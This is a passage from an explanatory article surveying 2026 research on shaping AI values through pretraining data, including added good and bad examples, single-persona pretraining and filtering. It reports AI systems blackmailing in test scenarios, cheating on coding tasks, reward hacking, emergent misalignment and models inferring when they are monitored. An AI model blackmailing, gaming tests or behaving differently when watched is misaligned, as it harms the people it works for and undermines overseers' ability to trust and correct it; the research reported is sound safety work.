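Good examples had by far the largest effect, and most of it survived post-training. Bad examples had little effect on the base model, and after post-training the model that had seen them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the bad examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the misaligned share rose to 74 percent and was still 43 percent after post-training.

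Guessing would score 50 percent, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect small models that could barely process the questions. The scores of 9 and 74 percent are too far from chance to explain this way, and they are the best evidence that the added text caused the change.

The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A forum post from the same project, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless further training moved models back towards their earlier misalignment rates, but the paper found that the rates hardly changed over about 730 million tokens of such training.

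The test may also measure role-play. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues take this to confirm that the questions have recognisable wrong answers. It also means the score depends on which character a model is playing. A small model that scores well has predicted how a well-behaved AI would answer a two-option quiz, which is weak evidence about what a stronger model would do over a long task.

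### Repeating the test on stronger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to extend the result to a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, trained another on the same amount of bad examples, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

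On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of more realistic conversation, the copies given good and bad examples behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy given none. On agent tasks, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, all three averaged about the same. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, which would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped.

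Kutasov and colleagues had more success. They used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The two companies' results are compatible because their later training differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in these runs targeted harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The kind of text may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of the model resisting temptation, in situations much like the test, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced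 it to about 3 percent.

A small amount of contrary training can undo the effect of such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the examples (2 percent) instead favoured a cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13 percent.

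A conditioned predictor should behave this way. Examples that fit both motives don't weaken the documents' influence, but 164 examples that fit only the profit motive can outweigh it. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning that sometimes rewards cheating could supply similar contrary examples.

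### One character from the start

The documents Tice and colleagues added describe many different AIs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead put a single character into pre-training. They wrote a constitution and had another model add short first-person comments to about 51 million documents, a tenth of the total. They chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful, plus a similar amount of harmless text. Each comment followed a special assistant marker and judged the preceding text by the constitution. The model being trained learned to predict both the document and the comment, so it still learned what the harmful documents contained.

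Post-training then used conversations written in the same voice. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding, because it is meant to attach the assistant to a character the model already has. According to the persona selection model, ordinary post-training instead assembles the assistant from whatever characters the data contain.

They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pre-training, some only at the end, some at both stages and some not at all. Another model learned nothing from the harmful documents. The tests included questions about the constitution and moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it.

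Models trained with comments from the start did best on both tests. On the dilemmas, comments throughout pre-training reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with the standard model, and by 19 points compared with comments only at the end. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the same differences were only about 2 and 4 points. This suggests that small experiments might understate the benefit, though two sizes can't establish a trend. Comments only at the end were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules.

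The character's voice seems to matter as well as the information. In tests at the smaller scale, third-person comments improved scores on the constitution very little. The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with conversations that matched the character.

This binding was fragile. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened every model's values and raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples prevented most of the damage. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the character persists through reinforcement learning, which developers use to produce the strongest agents.

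Their result on timing seems to conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, who found that good examples in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked about as well as examples throughout. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents closely resembled their test questions, while the drug trial and similar dilemmas required the model to apply its values to situations that nobody had written comments about.

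### What a model loses when the warnings are gone

There is less evidence for filtering training text than for adding good examples or a consistent character. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time after post-training, and also removing other text about AI lowered this only to 7 percent. Minder and colleagues filtered out harmful text in general, rather than text about AI, and this did not improve the model's choices in the dilemmas.

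Filtering also removes useful knowledge. For example, the blocklist caught a news report about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The filtered model scored only about one percentage point lower on average across seven general benchmarks, but none of these tests knowledge of AI risk. A model that had never encountered the idea of deceptive alignment would be a poor assistant for alignment research, the work that Hubinger and colleagues most wanted from a predictor. It might also fail to recognise a dangerous plan. Many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and few of these remain in the filtered data.

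Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some material. For example, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching.

A cruder remedy would be to stop publishing warnings. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, rejects this. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more scenario would add very little to the training data, and that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pre-training does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents that described Claude as a habitual reward hacker made it cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

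The argument about a single scenario is convincing, since even the smallest additions that Tice and colleagues tested contained hundreds of millions of tokens. The argument about post-training is weaker because it holds only for situations that post-training covers, and Claude 4's blackmail happened in a setting that its safety training barely covered.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's related concern that the problem may become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, because writing about those is much more negative. Developers can show a chatbot many examples of how a good chatbot behaves, but nobody has a real example of a well-behaved superintelligence, so developers would have to invent them.
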